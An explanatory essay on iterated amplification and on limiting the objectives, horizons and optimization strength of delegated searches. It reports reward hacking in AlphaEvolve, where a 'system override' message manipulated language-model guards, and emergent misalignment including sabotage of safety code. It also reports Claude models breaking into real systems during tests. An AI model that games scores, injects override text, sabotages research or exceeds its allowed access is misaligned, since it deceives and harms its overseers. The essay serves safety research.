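# Limiting the objectives, horizons and optimization strength of searches that an amplified overseer delegates

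## What an amplified overseer is and why it would delegate a search

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even judge. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, developed it from 2016 onward, for part of that time at OpenAI. The person supervising the training uses many copies of the model as assistants, so the supervision improves as the model does. A person with this help is called an amplified overseer. The method depends on breaking hard questions into easier ones, and critics have long worried that some skills can't be broken down this way. AI systems learn many abilities by trial and error, and often nobody, including their builders, can explain the reasoning behind them. An overseer who wants these abilities may have to launch a trial-and-error search and trust the result. It is an open question whether limiting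 what the search aims at, how far ahead it looks and how strongly it optimizes could make that acceptable, and how much ability the limits would lose.

### How amplification works

Every model learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute this signal for Go by counting the score, and a person can supply it for labeling photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. No single person can do these tasks well, and someone who judged economic policies by waiting to see how the economy grew would get very little feedback in a lifetime.

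Christiano's smallest example of the remedy is the question of whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The model A cannot answer this when a person H asks it directly, so H asks three easier questions: how to quantify solubility, how much table salt dissolves in a liter of water, and how much sugar does. A answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a liter dissolves 360 grams of salt or two kilograms of sugar. H concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. H and A produced this answer together in twenty seconds, though no single call to A could have produced it.

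Amplify(H, A) is the usual notation for the system made up of the person and all the copies of A the person consults. It is better than A but much slower. In the next step, distillation, the developers train a new, faster model to give in one call the answers that Amplify(H, A) gives after many. Then H works with copies of the new model, the developers distill that combination, and the cycle repeats. Suppose H consults two copies each time and A is useless at the start. The first distilled model imitates one person working alone, the second a group of three, the third a group of seven, and the nth a group of 2ⁿ − 1, though nobody ever has to assemble these groups.

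OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions that amplification depends on. A person must be able to identify the smaller pieces that make up a task, and must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided. In OpenAI's example, a person who cannot secure a whole computer network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

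Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and it must work out where an item ends up after σ is applied k times. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. It could look up one application of σ, and it split 2k applications into two rounds of k, adding one more application for odd numbers. With this help, the model learned each task almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The algorithm handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. So the cycle can be stable and efficient. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments give no evidence that people can split up real tasks, because a program did all the splitting.

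If the cycle ran forever, it would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine that replies exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) describes an infinite tree of people in boxes, each of whom answers a question or splits it and passes the parts down. In the stronger version, the people can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory, which lets the tree as a whole run any computation. HCH is a standard for what the answers should be. Zhu warns that readers often mistake it for a description of how a distilled model thinks, but the model is an ordinary trained network with nothing like a tree of consultations inside it.

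### Reachable skills and obstructions

Christiano also defined what it would mean for amplification to fall short. The definition uses a fixed class of policies (rules that map inputs to actions), such as all those a ten-layer neural network can implement. A⁺ is the amplified version of a policy A, and A ⪰ B means that the designers are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they think might arise. C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some policy B in the class is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. In other words, a chain of policies leads from A to C, and the designers are at least as happy with the amplification of each policy as with the next policy in the chain.

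An obstruction is a division of the class of policies into a low part and a high part such that no policy in the low part, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in the high part. A model that starts in the low part therefore stays there, however many times the cycle runs.

Christiano gives an artificial example of an obstruction. Suppose a person's brain holds a random yes or no for every possible string of bits, and the only way to retrieve an answer is to read the person the string, one bit per second. If an amplification step lasts N seconds, nobody can ever learn the answer for a string of N + 1 bits. This hardly matters if the answers are noise, but if they happen to encode how to make accurate predictions, a rival policy that has them will outcompete one that doesn't.

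Trial and error may create a more ordinary obstacle. A learner that tries a million variations and keeps what works ends up with habits that nobody adopted for a reason. There may be no series of small, sensible steps that leads to such a habit, because the only argument for it is that it has worked. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers a procedure that searches over simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. He thinks the overseer can't dismiss the result, because the program's success on the training images is a good reason to believe its label for the new one. An overseer who cannot work out what the program has picked up therefore lacks knowledge that the program contains.

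Christiano then considers a harder case, a forecaster that fills in a table of numbers by maximizing a mathematical quantity under constraints and reads tomorrow's forecast off the corner of the table. A person could confirm that the forecasts come true without knowing what the other numbers mean. Christiano thinks a careful enough reasoner might recover their meaning by looking for the interpretation that best explains both the constraints and the forecaster's success. He calls this discussion speculative. He worries more about opaque computations of this kind than about an agent that designs its successor by reasoning, whose reasons an overseer could at least follow.

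Zhu reports that HCH is similarly uneven across tasks. It can handle Go in principle because it can search the tree of moves. Translation between languages is harder because speakers know far more than they can explain, and Christiano suggested that at some point one has to fall back on brute statistical regularity.

Zhu's case for optimism is that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that with each 20-point drop in IQ, a person needs 100 years to do what the person above does in one. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. Even if this is right, it applies to HCH, which has unlimited time. Christiano wants a safe method that keeps pace with the unsafe one, so a skill that takes two billion years to reason out but a week to find by trial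 and error is still, in practice, behind an obstruction.

### Learning from outcomes

The unsafe method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model acts and receives a score at the end, and the training algorithm makes its actions more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. Nobody has to know which steps were good or why. A Go program can learn this way from wins and losses alone, and it may come to play moves that no teacher would have recommended. Unlike imitation alone, the method can therefore produce a model that surpasses its teachers, and it needs only a score and a great many attempts.

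Its characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which the model scores well in a way that the people who set the score did not want. Scores are nearly always proxies for what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually correlates with long-term benefit to society, which is harder to measure. A model trained hard enough on satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into rating it highly. The correlation held among the behaviors people had seen before, but training explored new behaviors, and the score did not favor the honest ones.

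### A search inside the overseer's reasoning

Amplification was meant to avoid this trouble, since the objective is implicit in how a person combines the answers to smaller questions. But the overseer can reason however it likes, and a person with many assistants can order a search that tries a very large number of candidates, grades each one and returns the best. That would get past much or all of the obstruction, but it would also bring back reward hacking, because the candidate with the best grade may have earned it by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

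*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, writing as William_S, 2019) compares two versions of distillation. Let s(X) be the grade that the amplified overseer gives to X as an answer to a question Y. One version samples many answers and trains the new model to reproduce the one with the highest grade. The other is a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the new model generates the answers itself and each training step moves its weights in the direction s(X)·∇log p(X), where p(X) is the probability that the model currently gives to X. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both versions arrive at the answer X that maximizes s(X).

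Saunders had called the first version imitation. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why, if the overseer searches only a little for safety and so does not return the highest-graded answer, a model that imitates the overseer wouldn't do the same. Rohin Shah agreed that the version did not sound like imitation and called it a way of doing reinforcement learning by random search. Saunders replied that he had in mind an overseer who is allowed to do anything, including search over all possible answers, and that this behavior is available by default. One could instruct the person to do only limited searches, but he thought it might be hard to do so while keeping the system capable, and said that "we need to figure out what 'safe limited search' actually looks like."

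Dai's second worry was that some bad answers might fool the amplified overseer into giving them a high grade. A long enough training run would then sample one of them, and each update would make it more likely, until the model gave it nearly every time. He wondered whether quantilization, which picks at random among the better answers instead of taking the best, might help. Saunders agreed about the danger and thought it affected both versions equally. He hoped the overseer could spend more computation on checking each candidate as the number of candidates grows, assuming that every deceptive answer fails some finite amount of checking. Alternatively, it might reject many good answers in order to be sure of rejecting the bad ones. He described both ideas as having "IOU status", and nobody in the exchange had an argument that either would work.

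Nobody in the exchange answered Saunders's question about what a safe limited search looks like. The question is hard partly because a search can be limited in quite different ways.

### The delivery vans

Suppose an amplified overseer runs the logistics of a parcel company and needs a program that assigns each day's deliveries to vans. It could work through the problem with its assistants, district by district, but it delegates the search instead. A procedure generates candidate programs, a simulator scores each one on recorded days of orders and traffic, and the overseer receives the program with the best score. The overseer sees the score and perhaps the code, but it does not follow how the search found the program, and the code may be as opaque as Christiano's table of numbers. If the search trains a neural network instead of writing code, the network may also come to run its own searches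 toward a goal other than the score that selected it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes this possibility, and Evan Hubinger explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021).

The overseer could limit this search's objective, the score that ranks the candidates. The simulator might count only minutes driven and late parcels, or it might estimate something as broad as the company's success.

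The overseer could also limit the search's horizon, which is how far into the future consequences count toward its score. The score might cover only one day's round, or it might cover a year, during which the assignments affect which customers come back and which drivers quit.

The remaining limit is on optimization strength, which is how far the search moves its result from what a trusted starting process would have produced. The overseer might ask for the best of ten programs like those an experienced dispatcher would write, or for the best of ten million, including programs that no dispatcher would think of.

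## Narrow, well-specified objectives

The objective looks like the easiest of these limits to tighten, since the overseer writes it. The usual advice is to make it narrow and well specified, but people tend to conflate the two properties. An objective is narrow if it concerns one small matter. It is well specified if a high score guarantees that the overseer got what it wanted. A customer's star rating for a single delivery is narrow but not well specified, because a driver can raise it by asking for five stars. Passing a proof checker is a broad objective, since the proof can come from any area of mathematics, but it is well specified because the checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before.

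A well-specified objective protects the overseer from a bad result. If a narrow objective protects anyone, it must do so differently, by limiting what the search interacts with and what the searcher learns in the process.

### How much an objective leaves open

Objectives can be more or less well specified. One way to compare them is by their free parameters, the choices a search can make in any way without lowering its score.

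Requiring a machine-checked proof constrains the search most. The search can choose the proof's route, its length and the names of its intermediate results, but not whether the theorem holds. (An untrusted searcher could still hide a message in these choices, which calls for different defenses.) A test suite checks a candidate program's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, so it does not constrain what the program does on any other input. A simulator adds its own errors, and even in the situations it covers, a candidate can score well by relying on something true only in the simulation. A judge's opinion constrains the search least, because a candidate only has to make a good impression.

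The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes all such scores as compression, since many different behaviors map to the same number. A strong search drifts toward whichever of those behaviors is easiest to produce. When people do the grading, an authoritative tone or neat formatting may be enough to earn a high score, because raters tended to approve of those in the past. When another AI does the grading, the model being trained inherits the grader's blind spots. Programs that check only the final answer give the same reward to a model that reasons correctly and a model that guesses and then invents its reasoning. This matters less to an overseer who wants only the answer, but it matters a good deal if the overseer goes on to use the model that the search trained.

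In the delivery example, the ranking looks like this.

| Objective for the van program | What a top score guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof that every parcel gets exactly one van and no van exceeds its load | Those two properties, for any day's orders | The length of the routes, each driver's workload, which streets come last |
| A test suite of 300 recorded days, on each of which the plan must meet every deadline | Deadlines met on those 300 days, at the recorded travel times | Every other day; the program might simply store 300 finished plans |
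| A simulator that counts minutes driven and late parcels | Few minutes and few late parcels in simulated traffic | Whatever the simulator gets wrong, such as the time it takes to park |
| An experienced dispatcher's rating of each plan | A plan that the dispatcher likes | Everything the dispatcher does not notice |

The proof offers the firmest guarantee in the table but covers the least of what the company cares about, since it shows only that each parcel is in exactly one van. The dispatcher's opinion can, in principle, take account of tired drivers and angry customers, but a program can win the dispatcher's approval without serving either. An overseer can combine objectives, for instance by requiring the proof and then ranking the programs that pass by their simulator score. The search can still exploit the simulator, but not by losing parcels.

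### Why almost every imperfect score can mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) shows that a simpler version of the true goal is almost never safe to optimize, even if it leaves out details without contradicting anything.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot's score counts only the attic and bedroom, no harm results, because any choice of rooms that scores higher than another is at least as good for the owner. A narrower score that counts only the attic is worse, because the robot will then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Leaving rooms out of the score is safe in this example only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any one included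 room. Ignoring differences in value can also cause harm. Scoring each room at 1 is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the score then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The general definition compares two scores over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the average total that policy π earns under the score in use, and J₂(π) the average total it earns under the true goal. The pair of scores is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the score in use and lowers the true value. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. The score in use can be trivial, giving every policy the same value, or it can be equivalent to the true goal, putting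 all policies in the same order.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all policies, raising a proxy reward can be guaranteed never to lower the true reward only if the two rank policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The cleaning robot's score, which counts only the attic and the bedroom, loses this guarantee once policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else, and another cleans the kitchen every day. The score is 0.1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, while the owner values them at 0.1 and 1.

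The argument is short if policies can take the past into account. Take two nontrivial scores, J₁ and J₂, that never disagree in the sense defined above. Some policy π* is best under both, and some policy π₀ is worst under both. The value of a mixture that follows π* with probability λ and π₀ otherwise rises steadily with λ under either score. Any policy π therefore has the same value as exactly one mixture under J₁, with λ = α, and exactly one under J₂, with λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one score and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and the two scores put all policies in the same order.

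Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that depend only on the current state. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly some policy together with all small variations on it. The set of policies whose score is close to the best contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, so a designer cannot avoid the result by considering only the policies in one of these sets.

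For any true goal and any finite set of policies, however, some non-trivial, non-equivalent score is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, which requires that the set not be degenerate in a particular way. The theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, and the designer's own score may not be one. A designer can also choose a very small set. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), one guarantee that a repaired score is unhackable covers only two policies, the one that is optimal under the repaired score and a reference policy.

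*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. Over any set of policies that contains an open set, every simulator is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to reality. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable score do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator. The paper does bound the size of these reversals. Let δ be the most that the simulator's probabilities for the next step can differ from the true ones, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. When a search looks about ten steps ahead, the margin of a reversal is at most roughly 100δ. At a hundred steps the bound is roughly 10,000δ. If δ is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible 10 at ten steps and 10 out of a possible 100 at a hundred. A simulator that is accurate enough for planning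 one day's rounds may therefore be too inaccurate for planning a year's.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict. One reversed pair anywhere in the set makes a score hackable, even if no search would ever come across it. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would rank that behavior low. A hackable score is also not certain to be hacked. They cite Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect scores by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

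Skalse and colleagues point out that if the score for a narrow task is treated as a stand-in for people's broad values, the pair will invariably be hackable. An overseer seems to avoid this problem if it uses the van score only to pick one program and makes all other decisions itself, but this works only if the candidate programs can affect nothing except the assignment of parcels. The safety then comes from the candidates' limited reach, and the narrowness of the score contributes little. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimization, unless they give up optimizing scores altogether.

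### Strong search and leaky scores

If the objective is good enough, perhaps neither restriction is necessary. Mathematics is the obvious place to test this. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is close to a pure case of delegated search. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. A scoring program supplied by the user gives each new version a number, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that are themselves search procedures. Each has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and may try millions of candidates. The procedures are hard to interpret, but each returns an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can examine.

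The method loses surprisingly little performance on problems that suit it. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and equaled it in 36. One problem asks for as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had failed to find such a set in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one within days, after the team advised it on the likely symmetry. The team thought the system was best at finding results within reach of known ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

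"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's searches. Some scoring programs checked a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere, and the search found constructions that satisfied it only at those points. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that covers an n by n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one cell bare in every row and column. The instructions asked for a method that works for all n, but the scoring tested only perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for every perfect square and erratic for other numbers. This is perhaps not cheating, but test suites likewise leave a program's behavior on untested inputs unconstrained.

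In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the score was precisely defined but depended on answers from language models. The experiment used a new logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind one particular door. The prizes are 0, 100 and 110 dollars, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only 83 dollars on average because convoluted questions confused the models. Rewording the questions raised the average to 94 dollars. AlphaEvolve then reached the full 110 dollars by manipulating the guards with a message that announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The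 final program earned the maximum score without solving the puzzle.

Something similar happened in a game of guessing a hidden mathematical function. A cheap model that knew the function was instructed to answer simple questions without revealing it. Certain phrasings sometimes made the model reveal the function anyway, and the best programs became those that got it to do so fastest. The team then limited the model's answers to "yes" and "no". This stopped the leak, though the model still answered difficult questions incorrectly.

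Careful scoring can prevent much of this exploitation. For a three-dimensional version of moving a sofa around a corner, the team avoided standard geometry software because its errors build up over thousands of operations. They wrote a scorer that moves the sofa in very small steps and counts only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. It certified a volume of at least 1.81 for a sofa whose true volume the team estimated at 1.84. The better of two earlier designs had a volume of about 1.77. The scorer took some extra programming and slightly understated the volume, but the search could not exploit it.

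Other users of AlphaEvolve draw the same lesson. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that were artifacts of a weak test suite or a defective scoring system. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists the tasks left to the mathematician, beginning with designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". An overseer who delegates such a search must still exercise judgment in designing the scoring program, but can do that work once, in advance, and split it among assistants.

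### Proofs that a machine can check

Much stronger searches have become practical when the objective is to satisfy a proof checker. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Because a computer has checked the proof, people can believe the theorem without retracing what the agents did.

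A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). For the other papers, a reader has to rely on the written argument, which puts them much lower in the ranking, close to a judge's opinion.

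OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. Three out of 722 is a low rate, although a day is not long to look for mistakes. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign, which a human reader can easily miss.

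Growth since 2025 has been considerable. For one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a construction, a second system to write a proof, and a third to translate the proof into Lean. This worked in three dimensions, where the proof was elementary. In four dimensions the proof used more advanced mathematics, and the team had to check it by hand.

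A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Small conventions can make the two differ. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, and so does dividing by zero. A careless translation of a conjecture can therefore be true for a reason unrelated to the conjecture. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since anything follows from them. A person writing the proof would probably notice that it was suspiciously easy, but a search that tries thousands of routes and keeps whatever the checker accepts will tend to find the easy route first.

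The same thing can happen with the vans. A proof that the program assigns every parcel on its list to exactly one van doesn't show that every parcel gets a van if the program can remove parcels from the list. An overseer would notice this from the definitions, but not from the theorem's name alone.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning also grows when mathematics is applied to the world. The Navier–Stokes theorem is about certain equations with a smooth outside force. The case with no outside force needs its own proof, and the checker can't determine whether the equations describe real water at very high speeds, which is a question for physics.

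This is still a good trade for an amplified overseer. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and checking the statement means going through its definitions one at a time, which divides well among assistants. For any task that the overseer can state formally, it can get past an obstruction without understanding how the search did so. It gives up every task that it cannot state formally, including the economic policies and transit systems for which Christiano and colleagues designed amplification.

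### Whether a narrow objective keeps the searcher narrow

The discussion so far has covered only whether a search produces a good result. A search that works by training a model also changes that model, and there is now evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in general.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model a selection of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model never did. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the users in the examples asked for it for a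 computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting person.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) addressed the objection that no developer would train a model on hand-picked examples, as Betley and colleagues did. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, picking ones they knew allowed such cheating. The objective was very narrow, since the tests only had to pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it became worse on a range of other measures. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research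 project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the bad behavior persisted in longer autonomous tasks. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did making the safety training more varied. More surprisingly, so did telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This fits the result with the security class, since cheating with permission does less to teach a model that it is a cheat.

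OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect that Betley and colleagues found to patterns inside the model that resemble a malicious character, and shows that training on a few hundred good examples reverses it. The effect is therefore real but fairly easy to undo once somebody notices it, which is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to treat its evaluator as separate from the task may go on to conceal its intentions, and an overseer who looks only at test scores would see nothing unusual.

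These results bear on specification more than on narrowness. In the Anthropic experiment, the trouble started because the model could satisfy the objective by cheating, and fixing the objective prevented it. A search against a sound proof checker gives a model much less opportunity to learn cheating. The results also concern general language models, which have read about villains and can come to imitate them. A small network trained only on data about parcels and streets has no villains to imitate, although the strongest searchers at present are all general models. An overseer can avoid the problem by keeping the result of a search and discarding the model that found it. That is easy when the result is a proof or a van program, but harder when the result is the trained model itself, as when the overseer wants a new skill.

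A narrow objective can also fail to limit what a searcher does while searching. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests had a bounded goal, and the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. Part of the blame belongs to the people who set up the tests, but the goal also specified only what to achieve and left the means open. Preventing the break-ins would have taken a working limit on the models' network access, not a limit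 on the goal.

### Two designs that rest on narrowness

Years before these incidents, Evan Hubinger considered what it would take to make a system safe by keeping it narrow. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger asks whether each proposal's objective is good, whether the trained model would really pursue it, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones in training cost and usefulness. Two of the eleven proposals depend on narrowness.

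One is STEM AI, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a network, to make sure that it considers nothing outside those subjects. The model's main attraction is that it would know nothing about people and so would be much less able to deceive them. The guard puzzle shows why this might help, because a searcher that had never read human language could not have written a message announcing a system override.

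Hubinger nonetheless doubts that the objective is safe in itself, because the best possible solver of science problems would probably develop goals that put it at odds with people, such as acquiring resources. Safety therefore depends on the sandbox, but Hubinger warns that a model confined to permitted problems could build another model as part of a solution, and that model might reason about anything. Developers would have to prevent the system from running internal searches, or ensure that any such search optimizes only its immediate output. Hubinger expects both conditions to be easier to enforce if the system lacks knowledge about people, but offers no method for enforcing either.

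Hubinger thought restricting a system to science could severely limit its usefulness, though cures for major diseases might be worth more than anything a general system would produce. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen the case that solving narrow, checkable problems is very valuable. They don't show that STEM AI would have solved those problems, because AlphaEvolve relies on general language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in plain English almost always led to much better results. On one problem, telling AlphaEvolve that a better construction existed was enough for it to find one. A model without knowledge of people would lose some of that help, but it isn't known how much.

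Hubinger also objects that STEM AI, alone among the eleven proposals, can't help make other AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about people. A company that built it might speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without matching progress on safety.

The other proposal is narrow reward modeling. People give feedback on an agent's behavior in one particular task, a second model learns from the feedback to predict what they would approve of, and the agent trains on those predictions. A detector stops the agent whenever it meets a situation too unlike those it trained on, and people inspect both models with transparency tools. Although the domain is narrow, the score is a learned version of a judge's opinion, the weakest kind in the ranking. Hubinger says it is very hard to determine whether the feedback would make the learned score correct even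 within its domain, partly because the agent might learn to trick the people giving it. Skalse and colleagues regard learned scores in general as almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

Inspection is also a weak point, because in this design the inspectors don't get the help from the model that amplification would provide. Hubinger suggests that they might verify that the agent cares only about its immediate reward, but this could limit the method to tasks where immediate rewards are enough. They might instead be able to check that the agent cares only about the current episode, such as a single delivery day, though Hubinger thinks that could be considerably harder.

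The remaining drawback is the narrowness itself. Hubinger leaves open how much it matters, since that depends on whether the economy needs general systems or could manage with many specialized ones. For the parcel company, the first heavy snowfall would create road conditions unlike anything in the training data. The detector would stop the program, as it should, and the dispatchers would have to plan the day by hand when they most needed the help.

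## Short horizons

Controlling what training rewards is easier than verifying what an agent cares about, as Hubinger's inspectors would have to do. On a long task, reinforcement learning normally credits earlier actions for the good results they lead to. A designer can instead credit each action only for itself. An agent trained this way would have no reason to prepare for anything, so the designer must also reward actions that the overseer expects to prove useful later.

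Christiano described agents guided by approval in 2014. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made the idea precise in *MONA* and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", meaning that far-sighted approval guides short-sighted optimization.

### Two objectives

An agent acts in steps. At step i it takes an action and receives a reward rᵢ. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

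rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

and so on to the end of the task. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If γ is 1, a reward at the very end counts in full toward the first action. MONA replaces the whole sum with

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

The immediate part is the reward that the step itself earns. For the approval part, the overseer estimates, without seeing what happens next, how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Neither part includes later rewards.

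This requires few changes to ordinary training. The developers let the agent finish the task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual training algorithm as though each step were a complete task.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a sensor so that it can misbehave unseen. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot flattering its user in one reply.

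### Why a two-step hack earns nothing

Suppose the parcel company lets an agent help design its own test. The agent first chooses a set of recorded days, then writes a van program, which the simulator scores on those days. The overseer checks the choice of days, but not very well. It mildly prefers variety and does not realize that a set of only quiet Sundays would make the test worthless. The numbers below are invented, and γ is 1.

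| | Varied days | Quiet Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the chosen days | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Program's score on those days | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the choice under ordinary training | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Credit for the choice under MONA | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training adds the program's score to the credit for choosing the days. Choosing the Sundays loses 0.1 in approval but gains 0.3 in score, so the agent learns to choose them more often. MONA credits the 0.3 only to the step where the agent writes the program, so it can reinforce only ways of writing programs. The choice of days is then trained on approval alone, where the varied set is ahead by 0.1.

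The overseer never had to notice the trick. If it had approved of both sets equally, an agent trained with MONA might still have picked the Sundays now and then, but their easy scores would not have made it pick them more often. If the overseer had preferred the Sundays, the agent would have learned to choose them. The overseer would then have made an ordinary mistake about one action, which is easier to find than a plan spread over several.

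Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action through that thing to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary training, such paths run from each action to every later situation and reward, but under MONA they reach only the current step's situation, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by making its action look better to the overseer than it is.

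The theorem is about incentives and does not rule out hacks. An agent may still carry out the first half of one because that half happened to look good. It is also hard to say exactly how the horizon affects performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91, the best possible total, and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

### Test-driven coding

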